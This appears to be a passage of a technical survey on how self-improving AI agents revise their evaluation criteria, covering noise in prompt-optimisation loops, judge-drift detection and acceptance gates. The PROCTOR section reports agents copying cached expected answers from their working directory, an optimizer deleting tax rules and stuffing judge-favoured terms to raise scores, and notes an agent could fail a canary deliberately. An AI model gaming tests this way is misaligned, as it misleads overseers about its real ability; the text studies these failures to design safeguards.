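All these approaches measure a change against a fixed standard, which may itself be wrong. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for a state in which a person's general principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together. To reach it, the person may revise a principle that leads to an unacceptable result, or a judgement that conflicts with a well-supported principle. In the wider version of the method, they also consider evidence and background theories.

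On this view, a new standard can be a correction even if the old one gives no reason to adopt it. The currency check failed reports that would previously have passed, so it could only lower the agent's score under its own checklist. The retailer would still welcome the check, because a total in mixed currencies conflicts with nearly everything else the retailer wants from a sales report. Some participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* revised their criteria in a similar way.

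Protecting the current criterion from change also preserves any mistakes in it. Suppose the retailer set the 100-word limit when it had five shops and now has forty. The summary no longer has room to mention every shop that needs attention. An agent that judges every proposed change by the old limit will never find a reason to raise it. Its criteria haven't drifted, but its reports become less useful as the business grows.

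One reply is to build revision into the fixed standard. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent will not choose to change its utility function, but the agent's definition may include such changes. Its designers could write a single function that depends on everything the agent has observed. The sales agent's fixed standard might be "what the retailer would want, given all the evidence so far". Raising the word limit in response to new evidence would then apply that standard rather than replace it. This removes much of the disagreement between the two views, but the deeper standard can also be wrong, and the agent would protect that mistake too.

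Coherence alone doesn't show that a revision was right either. In the earlier model of summary length, random errors alone could determine whether the summary and the criterion came to agree at 100 words or at 600. An agent that adjusts its reports to its criteria and its criteria to its reports can reach an equilibrium unrelated to what the retailer wants. The wider version of the method helps only if some of the evidence comes from outside this loop.

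The reason for a change therefore matters as much as its content:

| Change to the sales agent's criteria | Reason | Outside evidence | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert all amounts to euros | A reader finds a meaningless total | Exchange rates and sales records confirm the fault | Correction |
| Replace the 100-word limit with "concise" | The limit causes most failed checks | None | Drift, if such edits accumulate and nobody reviews them |
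| Raise the limit to 250 words | Managers can't find the shops that need attention | The retailer examines the problem and agrees | Probably a correction |
| Ignore readers who complain often | The number of complaints falls | The change removes it | Drift, if nobody chose it, and harder to correct later |

The second and third changes could produce identical summaries, but only the third was chosen by someone responsible for the reports, in response to a problem the agent didn't define. It could still be a mistake, since managers may ask for longer summaries and then not read them. The case for it would be stronger if the retailer said in advance what result it expected, such as fewer follow-up questions, so that later evidence could count against the change.

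### An early test with language models

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 would change their own preferences if they examined them. Agents that handle long tasks well must be able to step back and abandon a plan that isn't working. Lucassen and colleagues worried that a more capable agent might step back far enough to reconsider the goals its developers had given it. They call a readiness to change preferences on examination "preference instability", a different sense of instability from the one in the first section.

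In one experiment, models had to solve quadratic equations by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers interrupted each solution at intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The researchers intended to use only equations that the models couldn't factor, but two in the paper's sample transcripts have whole-number solutions that are easy to find by factoring, so some of the switches may have been unnecessary.

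Another experiment used the card game Dominion. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards, asked the models which card they preferred in each pair, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles are a weakness because a player who pays a little for each preferred swap can end up with the original card and less money. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it wanted to remove a cycle, it said yes every time under six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

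Lucassen and colleagues conclude that the risk factors increased with capability, but they call the results very preliminary. They also say that the smaller number of cycles is hard to interpret, because better models may be approaching stable preferences that still allow correction, or may be becoming harder to correct. Both models are now several generations old, and a wish for consistent preferences about cards is weak evidence of whether a model would give up a goal such as honesty.

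The card experiment also shows that a player's ranking can be consistent and still put the worst card first. A player can break a three-card cycle by reversing any one of the three comparisons, and each reversal produces a consistent ranking with a different card at the top.

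## Telling improvement from noise and drift

Whether a change of criteria was a correction depends partly on whether the agent improved afterwards, and a rising score is weak evidence that it did. The score may also rise because the judge became more lenient or because the loop kept a version that scored well by luck.

### Picking the luckiest prompt

Suppose the sales agent writes ten new versions of its prompt, and each one produces a correct report exactly 70% of the time. The agent tests every version on 100 cases, with independent errors. Each measured pass rate then has a standard error of

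$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}}\approx 4.6\text{ points}.$$

If an agent tests ten versions of a prompt that all have a true accuracy of 70%, the largest of the ten sampling errors averages 1.54 standard errors, or about 7 points. The best version should therefore score about 77%, and the agent would record a gain with no change in ability. On fresh cases, the same prompt would average 70% again.

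If the versions do differ, some of the winner's lead is real. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their true pass rates and $e$ the standard error of each measurement. When both follow a normal distribution, the real share of the winner's lead over the average version is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

With $s=2$ points, the winner appears to lead by 7.7 points on average, but only 16% of that lead, about 1.2 points, is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a model of this kind on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. With 16 test items, the real share of the lead ranged from 1% to 51%, depending on the setting.

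Hu and Tang then ran loops that reused one set of items to choose every change. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, the prompt-evolution method from the first section, when it had only 16 validation items:

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on held-out items |
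|---|---|---|
| TREC, sorting questions by type | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77, sorting bank customers' queries | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K, word problems | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

No fixed discount would correct these figures, because about half the gain was real on TREC and none of it was real on GSM8K. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 held-out items removed the average bias in Hu and Tang's own loops, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, which is as large as many real gains.

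Another remedy is to pick the winner on one half of the test cases and score it on the other. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) applied this method to the archives of 12 prompt-optimisation runs. The archives seemed to hold prompts that were 0.021 better, on average, than the ones the optimiser had returned. With the split, the difference was −0.001.

### Noise over many rounds

A loop repeats this selection in every round. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied seven methods that improve an agent's prompts, skills, notes or harness, over 1,030 independent runs. For two of the methods, they retested every intermediate version on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of the loop's one. The agents had gained 6.9 to 9.0 points by the loops' own scores, but the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points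 in the retests.

The candidates included better versions, but the loops couldn't identify them. In a separate test on 100 candidate skills, choosing by the score from one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as a coin toss.

Comparing two methods is harder still, because each run of a method ends with a different agent. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from evaluation noise and $\tau$ the standard deviation in true quality between runs, then detecting a true difference $\Delta$ 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

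$$N = \frac{15.7\,(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each method. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 published results, in which the new method led its best competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting that lead would take about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Only six of the 171 results averaged over more than one run, and none came with an estimate of variance.

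A gain too large to be noise can also be misleading. Where evolution had raised the score by more than 3 points, adding one sentence to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically exploited a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After Zeng and colleagues repaired those graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

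Gains on practice tasks may also fail to carry over to unseen ones. Across repeated runs in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, a method called Meta-Harness gained an average of 6.7 points on the practice tasks for knowledge work but nothing on the unseen tasks.

### Measuring what happens when nothing changes

A null is the result a measurement gives when nothing has really changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Phantom Gains* by giving an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same tests as the trained copies. Because this copy is frozen, anything it appears to learn or forget is a measurement error.

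With one answer per problem, the frozen model appeared to learn 6 of 200 problems and forget 9 between two evaluations, even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. Much of this variation came from the server processing requests in batches. In a separate check, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between passes with batching, compared with 4 when the server processed requests one at a time.

A common test for new abilities counts a problem as newly solved if the old model failed all 128 attempts and the new one succeeded at least once. The frozen model "gained" 7 of 25 competition problems this way. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but that single comparison was misleading, because the rate of false gains over 110 comparisons of the frozen model with itself was still 5.8%. Xu and colleagues found that the estimate of this rate was unreliable with four evaluations of the untrained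 model and became stable with about nine.

The replacement method pools eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem. It then uses an exact test to check whether the trained model succeeds more often than chance would explain, with a correction for testing many problems. The test found no gains when each evaluation of the untrained model was held out in turn and treated as a trained model.

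They then compared four ways of training on the same stream of problems. The last column covers 22 competition problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Source of the training signal | Change in accuracy, by run | Rarely solved problems that improved, by run |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model's correct answers | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 points | 10, 11, 8 |
| The model's own correct answers | +1.8 points | 2 |
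| Its own answers, filtered by majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 points | 2, 1, 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on its majority vote | +1.6 points | 1 |

Learning from a stronger model produced gains clearly larger than noise would explain. Self-training improved the model's results on some problems that it already solved sometimes, but on almost none that it rarely solved. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, even the advantage of learning from the stronger model was not statistically significant.

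Training the model on its own correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, but also caused real losses. The trained model gained 149 problems and lost 106, while the frozen model typically gained 10 and lost 8 over the same number of evaluations. More than half of the trained model's losses were larger than any change in the frozen model's success rate.

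In a test with ten harmful requests, self-training seemed to reduce refusals by 10 points, but the drop disappeared with 50 requests. Repeated tests could rule out only changes larger than about 11 points, so self-training may still have had a smaller effect.

The reinforcement learning runs also show how misleading a loop's own measurements can be. During one round of one run, the majority vote became more unanimous and its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, but the share of test answers cut off by the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

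These results come from one small model and three short rounds of training. The correct answers were fixed, so the experiments don't cover a loop whose criteria change.

### Did the agent change, or the judge?

If the judge changes too, repeating the test doesn't help, because every repetition uses the changed judge. Shan and Shao propose storing a varied set of reference responses and rescoring it as the loop runs. For criterion $c$ at round $t$, they define

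$$\text{Drift}(c,t)=1-\operatorname{corr}(s_t,s_0),$$

where $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the scores that the references received at the start and at round $t$. The agent can't alter stored responses, so any systematic change in their scores comes from the judge or its instructions. If the reference scores hold steady while the scores of new outputs rise, the outputs have probably changed. As the section on fixed criteria explained, this check misses the other two causes of semantic drift.

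A correlation also misses uniform shifts. If the judge adds ten points to every response, the ranking stays the same and the measure stays at zero, but more outputs clear a fixed pass mark. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a stricter prompt lowered a judge's overall scores for summaries by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between old and new scores was still 0.84, which gives a drift of only 0.16, so it helps to track the average change too. The measure also needs its own null, since a judge may give different scores when it rates the same responses twice. Shan and Shao describe the measure as an unvalidated proposal.

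In an adaptive loop the criteria are supposed to change, so it helps to score old and new outputs under both versions. Suppose the sales agent's logged pass rate rises from 60% in week one to 80% in week ten, and the same judge rescores the saved reports:

| Reports | Week-one checklist | Week-ten checklist |
|---|---|---|
| From week one | 60% | 78% |
| From week ten | 62% | 80% |

The new checklist accounts for 18 points of the 20-point rise, and better reports account for the other 2. Human judgements are still needed to determine which checklist is closer to what the retailer wants, because the table can't show this.

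Li's method continuously monitors a judge against anchors, which are 200 stored responses with human scores. After every fifth new output, the current judge rescores one anchor, and a detector checks whether the gap between the judge's score and the human score has moved from its starting average. The detector works like a gambler who starts with one coin and repeatedly bets that the gap has moved, and it raises an alarm if the total reaches 100 coins. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 100 coins is at most 1%. For assistant responses, Li ran ten detectors at once, covering five qualities in both directions, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 10% no matter how long the monitoring lasts. By contrast, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

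A second detector checks whether the scores of new outputs fall. If only this detector fires, the verdict is that the agent changed. If the anchor detector fires first, or within a set number of outputs after the second one, the verdict is that the judge changed.

Li tested two real changes to a judge on streams of 1,200 outputs. When a newer Gemini version replaced the original judge, the method blamed the judge in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and raised no alarm in the other ten. With the stricter prompt, it blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 on summaries. (Li's abstract gives 240 for summaries, but the detailed results list 120.)

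The results depend heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 outputs, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change of judge to the agent in 48 of 60 runs.

In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the agent had also become worse, but the verdict was still only that the judge had changed. Li designed it this way because a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable. In an adaptive loop, where the agent and the judge often both change, this verdict is a reason to rescore outputs with a trusted judge, and it doesn't rule out that the agent has become worse.

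### An effect that vanished and came back

In Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, an agent chose among eleven prompting strategies, such as working step by step or using analogies. A judge compared each response with one from a fixed strategy, and the agent then used winning strategies more often. Liu measured how far training on text tasks changed the strategies that the agent later settled on for visual tasks, which it received as text descriptions. The coefficient is

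$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert w_{\text{text, then visual}}-w_{\text{visual only}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{visual only}}\rVert},$$

where $w$ lists how strongly the agent favours each strategy. Zero means that the text tasks left no trace, and Liu treats values above 0.5 as strong. The judge in all three of these batches was nominally the same dated version of GPT-4o:

| Batch, 2026 | Access provider | Runs | Average $\gamma$ |
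|---|---|---|---|
| May | api2d | 8 | 1.18 |
| June | api2d | 8 | 0.00 in every run |
| 27 June | DMXAPI | 5 | 1.25 |

Liu calls a silent model update the "only plausible explanation" for the zeros. The batches clearly differ by more than random variation between runs. But all the runs in a batch share a provider and a period, so the eight runs are little more than one observation of what happened in June. The effect's return also complicates the explanation, because either OpenAI changed the model and changed it back, or the two providers were not serving the same thing.

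Both providers are third parties. Liu calls a separate DMXAPI result from 27 June (average $\gamma$ of 0.99) an official replication, but states in the paper's limitations section that no replication was done through the official interface. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider may serve a different model from the one it advertises, deliberately or by accident. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found such substitutions at many of the unofficial endpoints it audited, including one where the model sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of a much smaller model. These findings don't show that Liu was served a different model.

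The exact zeros may also mean that the weights were never updated, because the judge's replies failed or the software couldn't read them. The agent picks strategies at random, so even a judge with completely different tastes should leave slightly different weights in each phase. Liu also excluded a separate GPT-4o run with perfectly equal weights and zero accuracy as a "data artifact", which would fit the same fault. Checking the saved replies could test this explanation, and sending a fixed set of comparisons to the official interface and both providers on the same day could test the others.

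### What a study should report

A study of adaptive correction should first report how many changes to the criteria the loop proposed, accepted and reversed in each run. Otherwise, it may attribute results to adaptation in runs where nothing changed. In Mirzaei's experiment, for example, the self-check never triggered a reflection. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports that a revised improvement method produced a better harness in all three of its runs, while the original method did so in one of three. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, four successes in six runs would include all three of the revised method's runs one time in five. The paper therefore treats its gain on held-out tasks as unresolved.

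Results for each run are more informative than an average. In *Cortex* (2026), which evolves and prunes a coding agent's skills and rules, all four runs improved. Three reached pass rates between 80.9% and 87.0%, but the fourth reached only 52.2%. *Cortex* also measures the same harness twice to find the noise floor, and includes a group of ordinary bugs that the new rules shouldn't affect. The pass rate on those bugs fell by 0.8 points.

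Held-out scores need a standard error and a control. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) rescores the agent on its held-out tasks after every round, whether the loop accepted the change or rolled it back. As a control, it scores a non-evolving agent four times, and it calls for at least three runs of each method. With 40 held-out tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, so detecting small gains would require more tasks or more runs.

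Finally, the study should publish a log of the criteria. Each entry should contain the full wording, the evidence that prompted the change, the acceptance test result, and the judge's model and prompt. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that small edits to a judge's prompt can shift a study's conclusions, and keeps the original outputs alongside versioned records of the judge. For models behind an interface, *Real Money, Fake Models* adds to this list the endpoint's full address, the claimed version and the date of access. With this log and the saved reports, the retailer could find the week when "at most 100 words" became "concise", and rescore the later reports under the original limit.

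## Tuning and safeguards for adaptive correction

A log of criteria helps people find a bad change after it has happened. To stop one earlier, a designer has to decide how fast the criteria may change, how much evidence a change needs, what stays frozen, who may apply a change and when to undo it. Each safeguard takes time or computation, or rejects some useful changes.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how these decisions worked out in practice. It is a field report by one engineer who spent months running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment.

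### PROCTOR's failures and checks

PROCTOR, the system this work produced, divides each round among four roles. A Critic diagnoses failed cases, an Optimizer drafts an edit to the agent's prompt, a Teacher grades the draft, and an Orchestrator runs the tests and applies the edit. Only the Orchestrator can use tools. A second, simpler loop rewrites a judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to reference ratings, so it changes criteria directly.

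In an early prototype of the second loop, the optimizer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge began to write prose without any scores. The test code gave every unreadable answer a default score of 3 out of 5. The human ratings were closer to 3 than to the original judge's many 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the placeholder.

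A wrong label did more lasting damage. A data-processing bug labelled some noncompliant contracts as compliant, including one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt to raise its score.

In other runs, agents searched their working directory, found cached results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. One agent passed all 47 cases in a suite this way, but only 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them. A faulty test case exposed the copying because its reference answer called a full stop in a standard preamble a fatal violation, a conclusion no agent would reach by honest analysis. Wahi now plants such impossible cases, called canaries, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

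The judge was also more likely to pass explanations that used certain legal terms, so the optimizer made the agent include them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

| Failure | Check meant to stop it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted rubric | Apply the edit on trial and reject it if the prompt or its output format breaks | Test code that still turns unreadable answers into scores |
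| Wrong label | The Teacher's review of the edit; no mechanical check covers labels | Any edit that agrees with the wrong label |
| Copied answers | A sandbox without file tools, plus a canary | An agent that fails the canary on purpose |
| Judge's favourite terms | The Teacher looks for narrow rules and copied text | Wording that also pleases the judge on held-out cases |
| Edit that makes the agent worse | Retest and roll back | A loss that the tests don't cover |

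Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals by the automatic gates in about fifty rounds. Six were for edits that lowered the pass rate, three for edits that told the agent to use forbidden tools, and two for edits that added too many examples. The other two were the deleted rubric and a passed canary. The deleted rubric doesn't really belong in this count, because the prototype's gate promoted the deletion and a person caught it.

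### How fast criteria may change

PROCTOR limits each edit to two changed instructions and one new example, or to five changed instructions if the Critic has asked for a larger restructuring. Small edits are easier to test and undo, and they slow down an optimizer that is memorising the test cases one rule at a time.

Slower change doesn't remove a bias, though. In the earlier model of summary length, lowering the criterion's adjustment rate from 0.2 to 0.1 slows growth from 10 words per round to about 6, while an anchor eventually stops it. Slower change also delays useful corrections. If the sales agent could revise its checklist only every ten weeks, it might send ten reports with mixed currencies before it could fix the problem.

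Different parts of a system can change at different speeds. *PACE* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, refines prompts often and control logic less often, under tighter constraints. It outperformed versions that changed only one of the two. This result supports changing both, but doesn't establish that the slower pace for control logic helped.

A designer can also tie changes to events instead of a schedule. The system in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) may edit its evaluator only when the local evaluator and a real-world one disagree. Under this rule, the sales agent would keep its checklist until the retailer's verdicts contradicted it. According to the paper, the system's restrictions can reject useful, deeper changes.

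Frequent rewriting may gain little anyway. Wahi spent six rounds trying to make the code-quality judge agree with reference scores for 54 repositories:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning checks | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
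| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, same rubric | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric produced no measurable improvement. Wahi concludes that constraints on how a judge answers work better than advice about what to value. The table partly supports this, but the last round beat the original by only three repositories, and each round was run only once. Also, the reference scores for 39 of the 54 repositories came from a model that had been tuned against human scores for the other 15.

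Those 15 repositories show the danger of tuning a judge on too few cases. The final prompt matched 80% of them but only 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% of the other 39.

### How much evidence a change needs

After an edit has passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review, PROCTOR applies it and runs the training cases again. If $S$ is the old prompt, $S\oplus p$ the prompt with edit $p$, and $R$ the measured pass rate, the edit stays only if

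$$R(S\oplus p)\ge R(S).$$

This rule accepts ties, which permits drift. An edit that fixes three cases and breaks three others stays, and so does one whose effects the tests don't cover. Suppose the sales agent tests its checklist on saved reports that all have short summaries. Replacing the 100-word limit with "concise" changes no verdicts, so the new wording stays, and later edits can loosen it further.

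*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), a general model of acceptance rules, rejects ties for a related reason: two versions with equal scores could otherwise replace each other forever. But rejecting ties also blocks harmless preparatory edits, such as the logging edit from the first section that made a later repair possible.

Even a clear rise in the score may be noise. Suppose the current version passes 70% of cases, and a proposed change has no effect. If the agent tests each version on a separate set of 100 cases, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of

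$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.7\times0.3}{100}}\approx 6.5\text{ points}.$$

A change that adds nothing then passes a five-point threshold about 22% of the time. That figure uses the normal approximation. Counting whole cases gives about 24% if a lead of exactly five cases is enough and 20% if it isn't. About half the time, a change that really adds five points fails the threshold.

Using more cases reduces the noise. So does a paired test, which runs both versions on the same cases, because a case that is hard for both no longer affects the difference. If the two versions disagree on 10% of cases, the options compare as follows:

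| Test | Threshold | Worthless change passes | Real five-point gain passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate cases per version | 5 points | 22% | 50% |
| 400 separate cases per version | 5 points | 6% | 50% |
| 100 shared cases | 5 points | 6% | 50% |
| 400 shared cases | 2.6 points | 5% | 94% |

Pairing achieves about as much here as quadrupling the number of cases, without using extra tokens. In one PROCTOR run with 100 cases, testing took about 45 million tokens, while the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000. At that rate, testing with 400 cases would take about 180 million tokens.

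*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), which is unrelated to the framework of the same name, combines pairing with early stopping. It bets as Li's judge monitor does, starting with one coin, but only on cases where one version succeeds and the other fails. Each win for the new version multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each loss halves it. The agent accepts the change if the stake reaches 20 coins. If the change is worthless, the chance of this is at most 5%.

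The test accepts a change after eight wins in a row, or after one loss followed by ten wins. In the example above, a real five-point gain would win three-quarters of the disagreements, so the test would need roughly 230 cases. Even a real improvement tends to shrink the stake if it wins fewer than about 63% of the disagreements, so the test will usually reject it however many cases it sees.

ZayxShawn tried the betting test on small Qwen models that edited their own prompts, with 40 development cases. One available edit was known to help. Accepting every edit that raised the score led to about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% did not improve results on separate audit cases. The betting test accepted only the helpful edit in all five runs and used about 18% fewer evaluations, because it could stop early. When no edit offered a real gain, accepting every edit that raised the score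 led to 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. In a version with a smaller real gain, the betting test gained 14 points and missed another 4.

Another way to allow for noise is to accept an update only if a conservative estimate of its gain exceeds a set margin. The gate in *BRIDGE* (2026), designed for models that make predictions from tables of data, gets this estimate by recalculating the gain on many random resamples of the test cases. In its four main settings, the share of accepted updates that brought no real improvement fell from 12.5–20.7% to at most 1.7%.

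### A risk budget for the whole run

All these tests judge one change at a time, and the chance of accepting at least one worthless change grows with the number tested. If each test accepts a worthless change 5% of the time, independently, a run that tests 40 worthless changes has an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address this with a risk budget. Their design replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limits the chance that a whole run ever accepts a change that doesn't improve the agent. If that limit is $\delta$, test number $k$ can use

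$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the run lasts. With $\delta=5\%$, the chance of accepting a worthless change is at most 2.5% on the first test and 0.045% on the tenth.

Suppose the old and new versions disagree on ten cases. At the first test, nine wins are enough to adopt the new version. At the tenth test, even ten wins are too few, because a fair coin would produce them 0.098% of the time, which is above the threshold for that test. The loop becomes harder to change as it runs, unless it collects more evidence for each decision.

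Wu and colleagues posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it, and they now treat several early results as exploratory. Their clearest test simulated 2,000 runs in which a system adjusted a numerical method for calculating integrals. With only a quick check on eight cases, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the risk budget, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level also avoided every mistake, reached the same success rate and used slightly fewer comparisons, so the budget itself added no benefit here.

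In a second simulation, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. In one setting of that simulation, runs with the budget accepted 5.03 useful changes on average, compared with 5.36 for separate tests, and needed 20% more comparisons. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect rather than harmful ones. Preventing these can still be useful, because a change to a criterion may not alter the current score but can still matter for outputs that the tests don't cover.

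### Good changes that gates reject

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how many useful changes different gates reject. They ran each gate for 30 rounds, five times, on two models and three benchmarks of questions and programming problems. Their own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted changes that do serious harm, instead of the chance of any mistake. These are averages over the six combinations:

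| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving changes accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| ZayxShawn's betting test | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| Risk budget, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| Risk budget, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

The two versions with a risk budget accepted three changes across all their runs. These versions never made the agent worse, but they hardly improved it. Gao and colleagues used two standard statistical bounds for them, while Wu and colleagues' current experiments use other tests, so the comparison doesn't establish how well a risk budget can work.

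TRUST rejected about 86% of the improving changes and still had the largest average gain. One likely reason is that many of those changes were small or that later proposals offered the same improvement again. The rule of accepting any change that raised the score had an average gain only about a point smaller and ranked first in two of the six combinations. Its main disadvantage was instability, since its runs lost an average of 5 points from an earlier peak, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

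TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used here, it covers only changes that lower the score by at least 10 points, and it allows them to make up to 30% of accepted changes. Raising either limit lets through more changes, both good and bad.

Better statistics can't entirely remove this trade-off. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the highest performance a reliable loop can reach depends on the resources that verification and evaluation require.

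### Counting what breaks

An agent's average score can rise even as it gets worse at tasks it used to handle. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats each new version of an agent as a software release. It runs one candidate at a time on the development cases, and a release gate counts how many failed cases now pass and how many passing cases now fail. The gate also checks whether the repairs match the faults the edit was meant to fix.

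In one run, the third candidate repaired 42 cases and broke 28. PROCTOR's rule would have kept it, because 14 more cases passed overall. AgentDevel rejected it, and the next candidate repaired 25 and broke 3. The rejection may have delayed progress by one round and given up some repairs, but it avoided most of the broken cases.

Zhang also ran the system without this gate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites:

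| Version | Test score | Development cases repaired | Development cases broken | Releases with too many new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gate | 34.2% | 214 | 18 | 0 |
| Without the gate | 35.0% | 230 | 95 | 4 |

AgentDevel's gate rejected 42% of candidates and slightly lowered the final score, but the agent broke far fewer cases along the way. The gate didn't prevent overfitting. With it, the agent passed 78.5% of the development cases but scored only 34.2% on the test, probably in part because the same development cases were used both to propose and to approve changes. AgentDevel also sets no universal threshold for how many new failures are too many, so someone has to choose one for each task.

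Losses can still add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. If the sales agent may lose up to 2 points on currency handling with each edit, it could be 20 points worse after ten edits. Hamm and Zhang instead compare every category with its score at the start of the run, or with the best score so far. The total loss then can't exceed 2 points plus measurement error, however many edits the loop accepts.

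In the prompt-editing experiment, performance in a category fell sharply at some point while the average rose in 13 of 30 runs without such an anchor. This happened in none of the 30 runs with an anchor, but using one again means accepting fewer changes.

### What stays frozen

As in the hyperagent experiments, Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach. Their protected layer also covers the confirmation data, the statistical test and the record of how much of the risk budget has been used. If the agent could reset that record, it could give itself a new budget at any time.

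The layer also has to include everything else the score depends on, which in PROCTOR's case meant the test code and the working directory. Removing file access stopped the copying, but four cases then timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file. Adding an instruction to skip the file fixed only two of them until Wahi moved the new instruction to the top of the section.

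PROCTOR also holds out about a fifth of the cases in larger suites, and the Orchestrator receives only the overall pass rate on them. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain was only two more passing cases, and repeating an unchanged test often changed the result by one case. Most held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had no held-out set.

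Freezing data also preserves its mistakes. If the held-out cases had the same labelling error as PROCTOR's tax clauses, they would not have revealed the error. People therefore need a way to correct the frozen parts outside the correction loop.

Changing the evaluator also requires different evidence. Wu and colleagues point out that passing a test under the old evaluator doesn't justify replacing that evaluator. For the sales agent, the evidence could be the retailer's verdicts on saved reports. Collecting these verdicts takes the retailer's time, and they may need updating as the business changes.

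### Who may apply a change

PROCTOR separates proposing a change from applying it. The Optimizer can draft edits but can't run tests, and the Teacher can reject a draft but can't write one. A mechanical rejection always overrides the Teacher's approval.

The Teacher, a language-model judge, approved all six edits that later lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. It reads the text of an edit but can't observe how the agent will behave with it. It also gives the Optimizer feedback for up to three attempts, so the last draft may be more likely to be approved without being better for the agent.

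The mechanical checks can also miss new wording that tells an agent to use forbidden tools, because they search for known phrases. The Optimizer's instructions allowed up to four changed instructions and three examples, but the gate rejected drafts with more than two changed instructions or one example. Two drafts failed for adding too many examples, although they may have followed the Optimizer's instructions exactly.

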